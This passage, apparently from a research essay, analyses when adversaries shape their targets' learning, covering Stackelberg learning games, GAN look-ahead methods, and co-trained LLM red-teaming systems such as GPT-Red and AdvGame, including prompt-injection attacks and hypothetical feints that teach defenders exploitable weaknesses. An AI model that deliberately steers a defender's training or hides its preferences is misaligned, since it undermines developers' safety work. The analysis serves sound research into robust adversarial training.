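Their proof uses two games that look the same to the optimizer but differ in the learner's payoffs. In both, the optimizer can play a safe action that yields 0 or a risky one that yields 1 if the learner plays Left and a small amount ε if the learner plays Right.

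- In game 1, the learner always does better with Right. The optimizer's best commitment is the risky action, which earns ε.
- In game 2, the learner earns 1 for playing Left against the safe action or Right against the risky one, and 0 otherwise. By playing each action about half the time, the optimizer can make Left worthwhile for the learner and earn about 0.5.

A learner in game 2 can hide its preferences by always playing Right. An optimizer that does well in game 1 will then settle on the risky action and earn ε. Right is also the best reply to the risky action in game 2, so the learner has no regret. If the optimizer strays too far from the expected play, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm to keep its guarantee. For any optimizer, some learner of this kind makes it fall short by a fixed amount per round in at least one of the two games.

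Zhang and colleagues note that the optimizer could steer the learner in either game if it knew which one it was playing, but it lacks a way to find out. They show that a good enough estimate of the learner's payoffs solves this problem, as long as the optimizer uses only a small share of the rounds to obtain it. The optimizer then commits to a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg strategy, which leaves room for errors in the estimate.

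An optimizer that knows something about the learner's algorithm can use it to estimate the learner's payoffs. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round, the optimizer can search for the mix of its own actions at which the learner changes direction. If the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, an optimizer that knows the step sizes and exact update rule can play each of its own actions many times and work out the payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. Both methods require seeing those probabilities. An attacker that sees only a defender's individual answers would have to estimate the probabilities from samples.

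Learners with long memories are also harder to probe. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) points out that a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so an optimizer can't find out how it would respond to a new strategy by playing that strategy once. An optimizer that treats the learner as if it responded directly to each new strategy can need exponentially more rounds.

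This is the theoretical argument for the observability condition, though a deliberately deceptive learner is a demanding test. Gradient descent doesn't obviously train a defender to hide its preferences from a particular attacker. An adversary can also learn the target's learning rule over many training runs, as M-FOS did by facing a new naive learner in each trial. It has much less opportunity to do so in a single red-teaming run, where it sees one defender develop once.

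### The slower player leads

The rules of the Stackelberg game fix who moves first, but when both players are learning, their relative speeds can determine the order instead. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* for a decision-maker, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, and people who change their behaviour to get better scores.

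When two players learn at different speeds, time can be divided into epochs. The slower player updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster player then updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster player has almost reached its best reply by the end of the epoch. The slower player's result therefore depends on how the faster one reacts, which makes the slower player the leader, even if it isn't the more powerful player.

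For example, ride-sharing drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and log back on once fares have risen. The algorithm updates much faster than the drivers do, so the drivers can plan around its response.

To lead, a player doesn't need to know the other's loss function or differentiate through its updates. Zrnic and colleagues give a slow decision-maker a simple trial-and-error rule. It shifts its d-dimensional model φ by a small distance δ in a random direction u, waits for the population to adapt, measures the resulting loss L, and then updates with step size η:

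φ ← φ − η · (d/δ) · L · u.

Averaged over many directions, this moves the model towards lower loss, measured after the population has reacted. When that loss is a convex function of the model and epochs are long, the decision-maker's average loss approaches what it would get as Stackelberg leader. They prove a similar result for the reverse order, in which slow-moving people lead a fast decision-maker. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply here because the faster player approaches its best reply in each epoch.

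Short epochs can also be enough if the faster player uses gradient descent on a suitable loss function and starts each epoch where it left off. If it instead started each epoch at an arbitrary point, the errors from its incomplete adaptation could add up to a fixed loss per epoch for the slower player. With long epochs, the starting point matters much less because the faster player has time to adapt.

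Their linear regression example shows how a player that updates slowly can benefit from leading. Suppose a feature predicts an outcome with a true slope of 1, and people can raise their feature by up to 2. Their gain is the amount they raise it times the slope in the decision-maker's model. If the model is fixed, they should raise it by 2. But if everyone raises it by b and the decision-maker then refits, the slope falls to 1/(1 + b²), so the gain is b/(1 + b²). This peaks at 0.5 when b is 1, whereas raising the feature by 2 gains only 0.4. People who lead therefore raise it by only 1 to keep the slope from falling too far.

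The decision-maker also benefits when the people lead, as its loss above unavoidable noise falls from 0.40 to 0.25. When the decision-maker leads, it sets the slope at 0.2, and people raise the feature by 2 and gain 0.4.

Zrnic and colleagues simulated a classification version with 100 data points and one feature. People with a negative label could shift the feature by a limited amount to look positive. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, with 200 fast updates per epoch. When the limit was 2 and positive labels made up 10 or 50 percent of cases, both sides did better if the people led. When the limit was 1, or positive labels made up 90 percent of cases, both orders of play converged to the same losses. The results confirm the theory in a setting where the researchers could calculate both equilibria.

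### Slow adversaries and fast targets

The shaping experiments with M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM all used an adversary that updated slowly and a target that updated quickly. This favours shaping because the adversary's score includes the target's reaction, unless a developer scores each attack only against the target as it was at the time of the attack.

However, Zrnic and colleagues note that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, because the follower can respond to what the leader has already done. A slow attacker may have a stronger incentive than a fast attacker to anticipate its defender and still succeed less often.

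The red-teaming schedule runs two attacker jobs for each defender job, which gives the attacker time to adapt to a fixed defender. If the attacker gets close to its best response in that time, it is the follower. A developer who then chose between defenders by how well they held up after the attacker adapted to them would be rewarding the defender for shaping the attacker.

An adversary gains little from steering a learner that barely updates, however slowly the adversary itself updates. In the three-action game, a learner using multiplicative weights with η = 0.001 still plays Mid 23 percent of the time after 500 rounds of Top, down from 33 percent at the start. The optimizer loses more than a point in each of those rounds, and the small change in the learner's behaviour can't make up the loss before the game ends. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman point out that at a learning rate of zero, the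 learner no longer adapts and the optimizer's problem becomes easy.

A small learning rate is not enough to prevent steering in a long game. The hardness result covers learning rates as low as 1/T^0.99, which is tiny when T is large, but the learner's behaviour can still change a great deal over T rounds.

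## Generative adversarial networks: a generator that anticipates the discriminator's updates

In a zero-sum game, an adversary gains little by planning ahead against a target that learns well. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) began as a zero-sum game between two neural networks, but researchers added a shaping term because training was unstable. Training became steadier when the generator took into account how the discriminator would respond.

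### What the ordinary generator gradient leaves out

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns random noise z into a fake sample, such as an image. The discriminator D looks at a sample and estimates the probability that it is real. If φ stands for the generator's weights and θ for the discriminator's, the discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower,

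V(φ, θ) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real sample and E is an average. With unlimited networks and perfect training, the fakes would match the real data and the discriminator would output one half for everything.

In practice, training alternates between k discriminator steps and one generator step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1. The generator's step follows the gradient of V with respect to φ while θ stays fixed. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares this to reinforcement learning in which each draw of noise is an episode with a single reward that doesn't depend on what the generator does with any other draw.

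The generator has influence because the discriminator trains on the generator's fakes. It also has unusually good observability because its gradient passes through the discriminator's network. However, the ordinary gradient has no span because it contains no term for how the current fakes will change the discriminator.

This short-sightedness helps explain a common failure called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so each generator step moves partway towards that sample. The discriminator then learns to reject it, and the generator moves on to another. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common.

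### Looking K steps ahead

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the generator a way to anticipate the discriminator's reaction. Before each generator update, their method simulates K further steps of discriminator training against the current generator. It starts with θ⁰ = θ and repeats

θᵏ⁺¹ = θᵏ + α ∇θV(φ, θᵏ),

where α is the discriminator's step size. The generator then lowers V(φ, θᴷ) instead of V(φ, θ), and its gradient is

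∂V(φ, θᴷ)/∂φ + (∂θᴷ/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂V(φ, θᴷ)/∂θᴷ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient, computed against the discriminator as it would be after K more updates. The second, like the shaping term in LOLA, rewards the generator for producing fakes that make the discriminator easier to fool after those updates. If the generator concentrated on one image, the simulated updates would lower the discriminator's rating of that image, so the second term discourages collapse.

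The look-ahead is only simulated. The real discriminator still takes its ordinary step from θ, so the generator's loss can depend on K discriminator updates that are never applied.

Metz and colleagues first tested the method on points from eight small clusters arranged in a circle. Without unrolling, the generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without settling. With K = 10, it quickly spread its output across all eight clusters and converged to the data.

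They then trained small networks on images that each combined three handwritten digits, which gave 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of these the generator produced on average.

| Discriminator size relative to generator | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest. Metz and colleagues deliberately chose small networks, because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. A single step of look-ahead did not always help, and in another test it reduced the variety of colours, which they suspect was because it made training oscillate. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to K, the number of look-ahead steps.

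### A reward for leaving the target little to learn

In a zero-sum game, the effect of looking one step ahead takes a simple form. The adversary's reward is R = −V, and the target moves from θ to θ′ = θ + α∇θV. If the step is small, the change in V is roughly the step multiplied by the gradient. The step is itself α times that gradient, so

R(φ, θ′) ≈ R(φ, θ) − α‖∇θV(φ, θ)‖².

The squared length of the target's gradient measures how much the target can gain from a small update. An adversary that anticipates the target's next update therefore earns more reward when its behaviour leaves the target little to learn.

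Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, added this penalty directly to the generator's loss, without simulating any discriminator steps. They argue that it encourages the generator to spread out its samples, leaving the discriminator no obvious countermeasure. On the eight clusters, the samples spread out quickly, and they report that the method can work as well as ten steps of unrolling while running much faster. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training with a suitable penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium where the fakes match the data. The proof covers a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, which can circle such an equilibrium forever without the penalty.

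The penalty helps GAN developers, who want a good generator and usually discard the discriminator, but red-teaming developers want a good defender. If two attacks succeed equally often now, an attacker with this look-ahead would prefer the one that teaches the defender less, which defeats the purpose of training against it. An adversary can also leave its target little to learn without doing anything the developers want, as Shaper did when it collected every coin before a beginner could reach one.

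Developers can instead apply the penalty to the attacker's target. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) trains a classifier against a network that generates attacks, and penalises the classifier for the squared length of the attacker's gradient. This trains the classifier to leave the attacker little to learn. The researchers found that penalising only the classifier was enough to stabilise training.

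### Why the term disappears at a best response

If the target has already found its best response to the adversary, its gradient ∇θV is zero. The penalty is then zero too, and so is its gradient in φ, which is

2α (∇φ∇θV)ᵀ ∇θV.

Metz and colleagues likewise note that the second term in the generator's gradient goes to zero as the look-ahead K grows and the simulated discriminator reaches a local optimum. The term is also zero when K = 0, so in a zero-sum game it matters only when K is above zero but too small for the simulated discriminator to reach a local optimum.

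In an experiment on the eight clusters, Metz and colleagues kept the simulated discriminator steps but removed the second term, so the generator reacted to the updated discriminator without getting credit for influencing the update. Training needed three unrolling steps to become stable with or without the term. They suspected that the discriminator was almost fully trained at each generator step, so they slowed it down by giving the generator five updates for every discriminator update. Training then needed five unrolling steps with the term and ten without it. This is better evidence that the term helps than the main experiments, where the generator also benefited from facing a more advanced discriminator.

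The formula may explain why the shaping term halved the number of steps. Half of the penalty's gradient is the shaping term, which comes from changing the target's update. The other half comes from reacting to the updated target as though its update were fixed, and a generator without the shaping term still gets it. When the simulated steps are small, the correction grows in proportion to their number, K, so a generator with both halves needs half as many steps for the same correction. The match with Metz and colleagues' result may be a coincidence, because they used a more complicated optimiser and the approximation may not hold over ten steps.

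Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates instability with the game that Kim and colleagues also used. Each player controls one number, and the payoff is their product, V = φθ. The solution is for both numbers to be zero. The same game shows what each half does. Suppose both players update at the same time with a step size of 0.1.

- With ordinary gradients, they spiral outwards and end up about 145 times as far from the solution after 1,000 updates.
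- If the generator reacts to the discriminator's predicted next step but treats that step as fixed, they circle the solution without getting closer.
- If the generator also accounts for its influence on that step, they spiral inwards and cover more than 99 percent of the distance to the solution in 1,000 updates.

### When the generator's loss is not zero-sum

Early in training, the discriminator can often reject fakes with near certainty. The original loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), is then almost flat, so the generator gets very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This non-saturating loss gives a stronger gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects the fakes, and it keeps the same equilibrium under ordinary training. But the generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, so the game is not zero-sum.

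The effect of looking one step ahead is then α(∇θV)ᵀ∇θR, which can be positive. The adversary may gain from what the target learns, and may have a reason to teach the target something false.

For example, suppose every real sample is the number 1 and the generator always outputs a number m. The discriminator has a single weight w and outputs the logistic function of w times the sample. It starts at w = 0, so it rates everything as 50 percent likely to be real. One small training step moves w to α(1 − m)/2. The generator's reward after that step, apart from a constant, is approximately

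- −α(1 − m)²/4 with the original zero-sum loss, which is highest at m = 1;
- αm(1 − m)/4 with the non-saturating loss, which is highest at m = 0.5.

With the zero-sum loss, the generator does best by copying the real data, which leaves the discriminator nothing to learn. With the non-saturating loss, it does better by producing 0.5 instead. The discriminator then learns that larger numbers are more likely to be real, which also raises its rating of 0.5 above 50 percent. A fake that matched the data perfectly would have left that rating unchanged.

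The generator's advantage depends on how simple the discriminator is, because a larger network could learn that 1 is real and 0.5 is fake. Metz and colleagues appear to have used the non-saturating loss in their experiments on ordinary photographs, and unrolling still made the generated images more varied. But the example shows that the shaping term's stabilising effect in a zero-sum game doesn't automatically carry over to other losses. Red-teaming is not exactly zero-sum either, so the reward for looking ahead could similarly favour misleading the defender over leaving it little to learn.

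### Two learning rates

Letting the discriminator learn faster than the generator is a way to stabilise a GAN with less computation. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates. The generator usually changes slowly, so the discriminator has time to adapt to it. The method improved on conventional training for two GAN designs across several image datasets and one text dataset.

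Heusel and colleagues proved that this kind of training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change on its own. The proof assumes that both learning rates shrink over time and that the generator's becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's. It also assumes that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed, and that the generator would converge against a discriminator that had fully adapted to it. The gradients must change smoothly, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a very common component.

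The generator still follows its ordinary gradient, so a faster discriminator doesn't add a shaping term. In a zero-sum game, though, it makes the term less necessary, because the term vanishes once the discriminator reaches its best response. The ordinary generator gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of V after the discriminator has fully adapted. A generator that ignores the discriminator's future updates therefore takes the same small step as one that anticipates them, and effectively becomes the leader in the order of play.

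This doesn't always hold when the game isn't zero-sum. Even when the discriminator is at its own optimum, the generator can benefit from changing the discriminator's weights, as in the single-weight example.

Here too, learning rates alone are a poor guide. Heusel and colleagues point out that a generator may have a higher learning rate than the discriminator and still disturb the discriminator only slightly. Researchers have also disagreed about the best update schedule. As of late 2016, Goodfellow thought that one simultaneous step for each network worked best in practice, and he reported in his tutorial that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement.

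### Adversarial losses in current generators

These GAN experiments date from 2014 to 2019, but researchers still use adversarial losses. They still have no general proof that training will converge, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes extra discriminator steps and regularisation as practical fixes.

Adversarial training is now commonly used to speed up diffusion models, which create images, video or sound by removing noise over many steps. A student model learns to generate the same kind of output in one or a few steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes methods in which a discriminator compares the student's output with real data or with samples from the original model. *ROAD* (2026) applies adversarial training to one-step image generation, and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) alternates generator and discriminator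 updates to train a one-step audio model.

In *NitroFusion2* (2026), most of the discriminator is a frozen, pretrained diffusion model, and only small added parts continue to learn, so the student can influence only those parts. The student trains to raise the current discriminator's rating of its samples, and this adversarial loss has no term for the discriminator's next update.

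## Automated red-teaming with defenders trained at the same time

Language model developers now train attackers and defenders against each other, much like the generator and discriminator in a generative adversarial network. The attacker and defender exchange text, so the attacker doesn't receive a gradient through the defender's network the way a generator does through the discriminator. Instead, the attacker is trained with reinforcement learning and receives its reward after a judge scores the defender's response.

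The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. GPT-Red mostly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task.

### GPT-Red's training loop

The training method repeats seven steps.

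1. The software picks a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where in the task the attack will appear and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and then submits one final attack.
4. The software checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing its task.
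7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In step 3, the attacker can see how the defender responds to each draft. It often also sees the probabilities the defender gave to its words and feedback from judging models. OpenAI discards these trial runs once the attacker submits, so the defender apparently doesn't train on them, and it has no memory of them during the final attack. The attacker can therefore use the trial runs to learn about the defender but not to mislead it. It influences the defender's training only through the submitted attack, which also determines its own reward, so a feint would mean giving up some reward, as in the two-attack example.

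The trial runs let GPT-Red observe the defender much better than an attacker could by sending a single prompt and never seeing a reply. In an OpenAI test, an attacker that was not learning succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each trial run than when it made the same number of independent attempts. But trial runs show only what the defender is like now. GPT-Red starts each episode without a record of earlier ones, so anything it knows about how the defender has changed has to be in its weights.

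The reward for an attack depends on a single run of the defender and arrives before step 7, when the defender first learns from that attack. The span condition therefore fails for changes to the defender's weights, but it can still hold within an episode. In some training tasks, the attacker talks with the defender for several turns before making its final request. The final reward can then reinforce an early message that helps only later, as it did when Weis and colleagues trained agents against a frozen target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red has had less training on these longer attacks.

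### Whether the defenders were still learning

OpenAI's paper is unclear about whether the defenders in the final run were still being trained. The abstract says that GPT-Red attacked a population of "simultaneously-trained defender agents", and the description of the method agrees. The section on the final run says only that GPT-Red trained on a suite of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper explicitly calls the defenders frozen only in an early run with nine of them.

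These descriptions are compatible if OpenAI started with copies of its past models and kept training them during the run. That seems the more likely reading, because the abstract describes how the company created GPT-Red, but the paper never states it. It also doesn't give learning rates or say how many updates each side received, so outsiders can't tell whether the speed condition was met.

The training would not have rewarded GPT-Red for shaping the defenders, whether they were frozen or updating. If they were frozen, GPT-Red could not influence them and had no incentive to shape them during that run. If they were updating, it could influence them, but each attack earned its reward before the defender had learned from it, so any incentive to shape them would have been hidden from GPT-Red, in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

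The difference would matter if OpenAI added up reward over many episodes. This would not create an incentive to shape frozen defenders, but it could create one to shape defenders that update during those episodes. OpenAI has already tested GPT-Red with a longer memory, on ten data-theft tasks in sequence, and it carried lessons from one attempt to the next. That was an evaluation against an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, not a training run. A training run with the same memory, a single reward for the whole sequence and a defender that updated between tasks would come close to meeting the first four conditions.

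### How attackers adapt to their defenders

OpenAI studied the learning process in smaller, controlled runs, where both models did update. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to block an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. The researchers also tested attackers against defenders saved at different points in training. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well mainly against the defender it had trained with.

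A naive learner would adapt in the same way, so adaptation alone is not evidence of shaping. In the early run with nine frozen defenders, the attacks GPT-Red found for one defender didn't always work on the others, which shows that it had learned to tailor attacks to its target. None of those defenders could learn, so the tailoring could not have been shaping.

The defenders' results also show no sign that attackers were teaching them the wrong things. In the controlled runs, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily and ended higher than that of defenders trained against frozen attackers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports a similar benefit for its system, AdvGame. Freezing the attacker raised the success rate of attacks on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 8.5 to 16.6 percent, but barely changed it on another benchmark, HarmBench. This is only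 indirect evidence about shaping, because a general benchmark could miss a weakness that only one attacker could exploit.

### The loop between model generations

OpenAI also runs a slower loop across successive models. It has used attacks from GPT-Red and its predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. It started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI expects each more robust model to give the next red-teamer a better training signal, and calls this cycle a flywheel.

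The red-teamers in this loop influence the next model because their attacks become part of its training. The targets also change a lot between generations. In tests on one family of attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent, although red-teaming was not the only difference between the two models. But GPT-Red's training reward did not depend on how GPT-5.6 later turned out, so any reward for shaping in this loop would have to come through outer selection.

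That would require a process that measures red-teamers by their results across generations and passes on whatever made the best ones succeed. OpenAI doesn't describe choosing among red-teamers this way, or say that GPT-Red's weights will carry over to its successor. If the next red-teamer starts from the latest production model, as GPT-Red did, it will descend from the model that was learning to resist attacks. The methods and training tasks would still carry over, and OpenAI could keep the ones that seemed to work best. But this selection would be weak, because there have been only a handful of generations so far.

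Its direction would depend on what OpenAI counted as success. If OpenAI kept the methods that led to the most robust production models, it would favour red-teamers that teach their targets well. If it kept the methods whose red-teamers most often beat the newest model, it could favour shaping, because a red-teamer that had left that model with a weakness would look stronger. OpenAI's main comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers avoids this problem because the target, GPT-5.1, had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, so none of them could have raised GPT-Red's score by weakening that model beforehand.

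### Training on the weaker half of the attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on only some of the attacks that GPT-Red produced. For one set, it measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

This resembles the feint in the two-attack example, except that OpenAI, not GPT-Red, held back the strong attacks. It did so to test whether the model's defences would generalise, and GPT-Red earned nothing from it. The defences did generalise. On held-out evaluations that included the stronger attacks, as well as datasets and a type of task that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, its resistance rate rose above 50 percent in every case and reached 89 percent in one.

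The result casts doubt on the two-attack example's assumption that any effort the defender put into attack B came at the expense of attack A. If learning about B instead left A's success rate at 0.50, playing B and then A would earn 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, less than the 1.04 from playing A and then B. If learning about B made the defender better at stopping A, the feint would earn even less. An attacker gains from a feint only if what the defender learns from it doesn't help against the attack being saved.

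The choice of training data could still matter if the attacker were rewarded over a longer period. Feints are harder when the defender trains only on successful attacks, but easier when it trains on the weaker half of attacks, because those are the ones the attacker loses least by wasting.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4 percent, lower than against any earlier model tested. One might expect a higher rate if the attacks had taught GPT-5.6 a weakness that GPT-Red could easily exploit.

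### Three published co-training systems

Researchers have described several smaller systems in more detail. Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender. AdvGame and AdvGRPO (from *Learning to Attack and Defend*) keep the two separate. The table compares these systems with GPT-Red.

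| System | What the attacker's reward covers | What the attacker can observe | Updates | Choice of final models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | One submitted attack | The defender's responses to drafts in the same episode | Both models after each round in the general method, ratio not given | No selection of attackers by later results described |
| Self-RedTeam | One attack and one reply | The seed prompt | Both roles in one update | No rule given in the main text |
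| AdvGame | A comparison of two attacks on the same seed | The seed prompt | Both models at every iteration | Attacker and defender from the same training step |
| AdvGRPO | Each prompt separately | The seed objective, plus earlier turns in longer conversations | Ten steps for one model, then ten for the other | Defender from the point where the attack reward levels off |

None of these systems sums the attacker's reward across a defender update. AdvGame's loss also includes a stop-gradient, so training treats the defender's replies as fixed data instead of differentiating through the defender.

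AdvGRPO can use a horizon shorter than the episode. In multi-turn conversations, each of the attacker's prompts earns a reward based on the defender's reply to that prompt. A refused prompt earns almost none of this reward, even if it helps a later prompt succeed, which removes most of the incentive to shape the defender within a conversation. But a judge gives a second reward for the prompts as a series, including how well they build on one another. The attacker may still learn to set up later prompts, because the judge rewards prompts that look like good preparation. These multi-turn rewards didn't affect the defenders whose results the paper reports, because those defenders trained only against single-prompt attackers.

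Two other systems update the attacker against the defender's current version. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker receives only the original prompt and has no access to the defender's weights or gradients. *MAGIC* (2026) describes an attacker that maximises its reward "by anticipating the defender's reaction". This reaction seems to be the defender's reply rather than its next update, because the attacker is trained with the same kind of objective as the defender, applied to the attack prompt.

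### Harmless requests and what shaping might look like

The attackers in AdvGame and Self-RedTeam work with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They rewrite the harmless ones to look suspicious and earn reward if the defender refuses them. This discourages the defender from refusing everything.

It also suggests how shaping could work in red-teaming. Suppose an attacker writes many harmless requests in an unusual style. The defender refuses some of them, and training then pushes it to accept requests in that style. Harmful requests in the same style might then succeed more often. The attacker need not sacrifice any reward in the first stage, since it earns reward for every refusal.

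A short-sighted attacker could go through the same two stages by doing whatever worked at the time, so seeing this pattern in a training run would not prove that the attacker had learned to set up the second stage. The current rewards give the attacker no credit for doing so. An attacker rewarded across defender updates would get that credit, and might start with harmless requests even when harmful ones would bring more reward at first.

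In GANs, looking ahead rewards the adversary for leaving its target little to learn. That result doesn't have to apply to AdvGame, because AdvGame isn't zero-sum. Its designers rejected a zero-sum reward because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, they rewarded the attacker for making the defender treat harmful requests as harmless and harmless ones as harmful. Self-RedTeam uses a zero-sum reward for each game's outcome, but adds separate rewards for following the required format and keeping the original request's intent.

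Self-RedTeam proves that if its zero-sum game reaches equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero. In a zero-sum game, the shaping term also vanishes once the defender reaches its best response. But real training may never reach that point, and the theorem doesn't limit what an attacker could gain before then.

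### Comparing attacks on the same defender

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, even a short-sighted learner could get credit for the benefits of its own earlier behaviour. AdvGRPO's training method largely avoids this. For each harmful objective, a single-prompt attacker makes eight independent attempts, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. All eight face the same version of the defender, so if earlier attacks had weakened it, the average would rise along with the individual scores, and no attempt would get extra credit for the weakening.

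AdvGame does much the same by comparing two attacks on the same seed and the same version of the defender. Neither method would protect against outer selection among attackers that each had their own defender.

The same calculation limits what AdvGRPO's defender learns. If all the attempts in a group receive identical rewards, the algorithm ignores that group, so the defender learns nothing from eight attempts that all end in outright refusals. A feint would therefore have to succeed at least some of the time to have any effect. In AdvGame, the judge picks the better of two replies to each attack, even if both are safe. A failed attack can still change the defender, so feints would be easier to carry out there.

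The two papers also tested changes relevant to the speed condition. AdvGame generates its training conversations with running averages of each model's recent weights, which should reduce the effect of any single update. Without the averaging, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 49.5 percent of the time instead of 8.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to each other's latest changes. Averaging should also reduce what an attacker could gain from one misleading batch of attacks, although the experiment didn't test this.

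In AdvGRPO, switching between the models after every step instead of every ten made little difference. The HarmBench success rate went from 4.9 to 6.0 percent, with a standard deviation of more than one point in each case. Faster switching would not give the attacker an incentive to shape the defender here, because no attack is rewarded for what happens after a switch.

### What "population" means

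Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, address prompt injections against agents that use tools such as web search. The Self-RedTeam paper describes Wang and colleagues' method as population-based training. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, that term meant replacing the worst learners with copies of the best, which can reward acting for the sake of later rounds. But researchers also use "population" for a collection of opponents with no copying, so the label alone doesn't show that Wang and colleagues select attackers by their results.

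OpenAI's population is a collection of this kind. The software picks a defender for each episode, and the paper doesn't mention replacing weaker defenders with copies of stronger ones. *CoER* (2026), another system for defending against prompt injection, refers to "historical-population serving", which suggests a store of earlier models but doesn't rule out such replacement.

Training the defender against a store of past attackers as well as the current one would probably make shaping harder. The current attacker would supply only part of the defender's training data, so it would have less influence. The defender would also keep practising against older attacks, so it would be harder for the attacker to distract the defender from one of them and bring that attack back later.

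OpenAI found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while one facing a varied set learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses. Probing lets the attacker observe more about each defender. Using many defenders also does little to weaken the attacker's influence if they all learn from the same attacker and will meet it again.

### Shaping and the loss of diversity

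None of the papers on GPT-Red, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO presents a test for shaping among its main results. Most of them do discuss attackers that end up using only a few kinds of attack. Training against such an attacker can leave a defender poorly prepared for other attacks, which could look as though the attacker had deliberately limited what the defender learned.

The AdvGRPO researchers give a simpler explanation. Their algorithm reinforces whatever works reliably and doesn't reward trying something different. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, which was not being trained. Two of the attackers each had an added mechanism meant to keep their wording varied. One made the wording somewhat more diverse but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 percent. The other had almost no effect on either. All three attackers still relied on a narrow range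 of strategies.

Self-RedTeam's experiments support this explanation. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks. When the defender was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. If attackers narrowed their attacks to control what defenders learned, they should not narrow them against a fixed defender, which can't learn.

A loss of diversity in attacks can still harm a defender even when the attacker has no incentive to cause that harm. AdvGRPO's defenders did well on some benchmarks but were weaker against DAN, a set of attacks unlike those they had trained on. DAN attacks succeeded against them at least 24.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent against AdvGame's defender. The researchers suspect the attacker's narrow range was responsible. An attacker with a longer-term objective might exploit such a gap by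 changing its approach once the defender had specialised, but the paper doesn't report that its attacker did this.

A direct test for shaping would compare two copies of a defender trained against different attackers. Researchers would train one copy on attacks from the attacker under study, and the other on equally successful attacks from a model that had only ever faced frozen defenders. They would then freeze the original attacker and test it against both copies. Ordinary training should make the first copy harder for it to beat, because that copy has practised against its attacks. If the first copy were easier to beat, that would suggest the attacker had taught it something that helps the attacker. OpenAI's tests of saved attackers against saved defenders are the closest published experiment, but they lack this comparison because all the defenders had learned from the same attacker.

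## Self-play with shared weights and with task-setters

Self-RedTeam uses self-play, in which a model trains against itself or a copy of itself. Its attacker and defender share one set of weights, so anything the adversary learns also changes the target. When one model sets tasks for another, adversary and target are hard to distinguish for a different reason. A task-setter rewarded when its student struggles looks like an adversary, but its developers want it to be a good teacher. In 2026, one group rewarded a task-setter directly for what its student learned.

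### One model on both sides

Let w be the shared weights. The attacker's reward is R(φ, θ) as before, except that φ and θ are now both equal to w. In a zero-sum game, each training step moves w by

α(∇φR − ∇θR).

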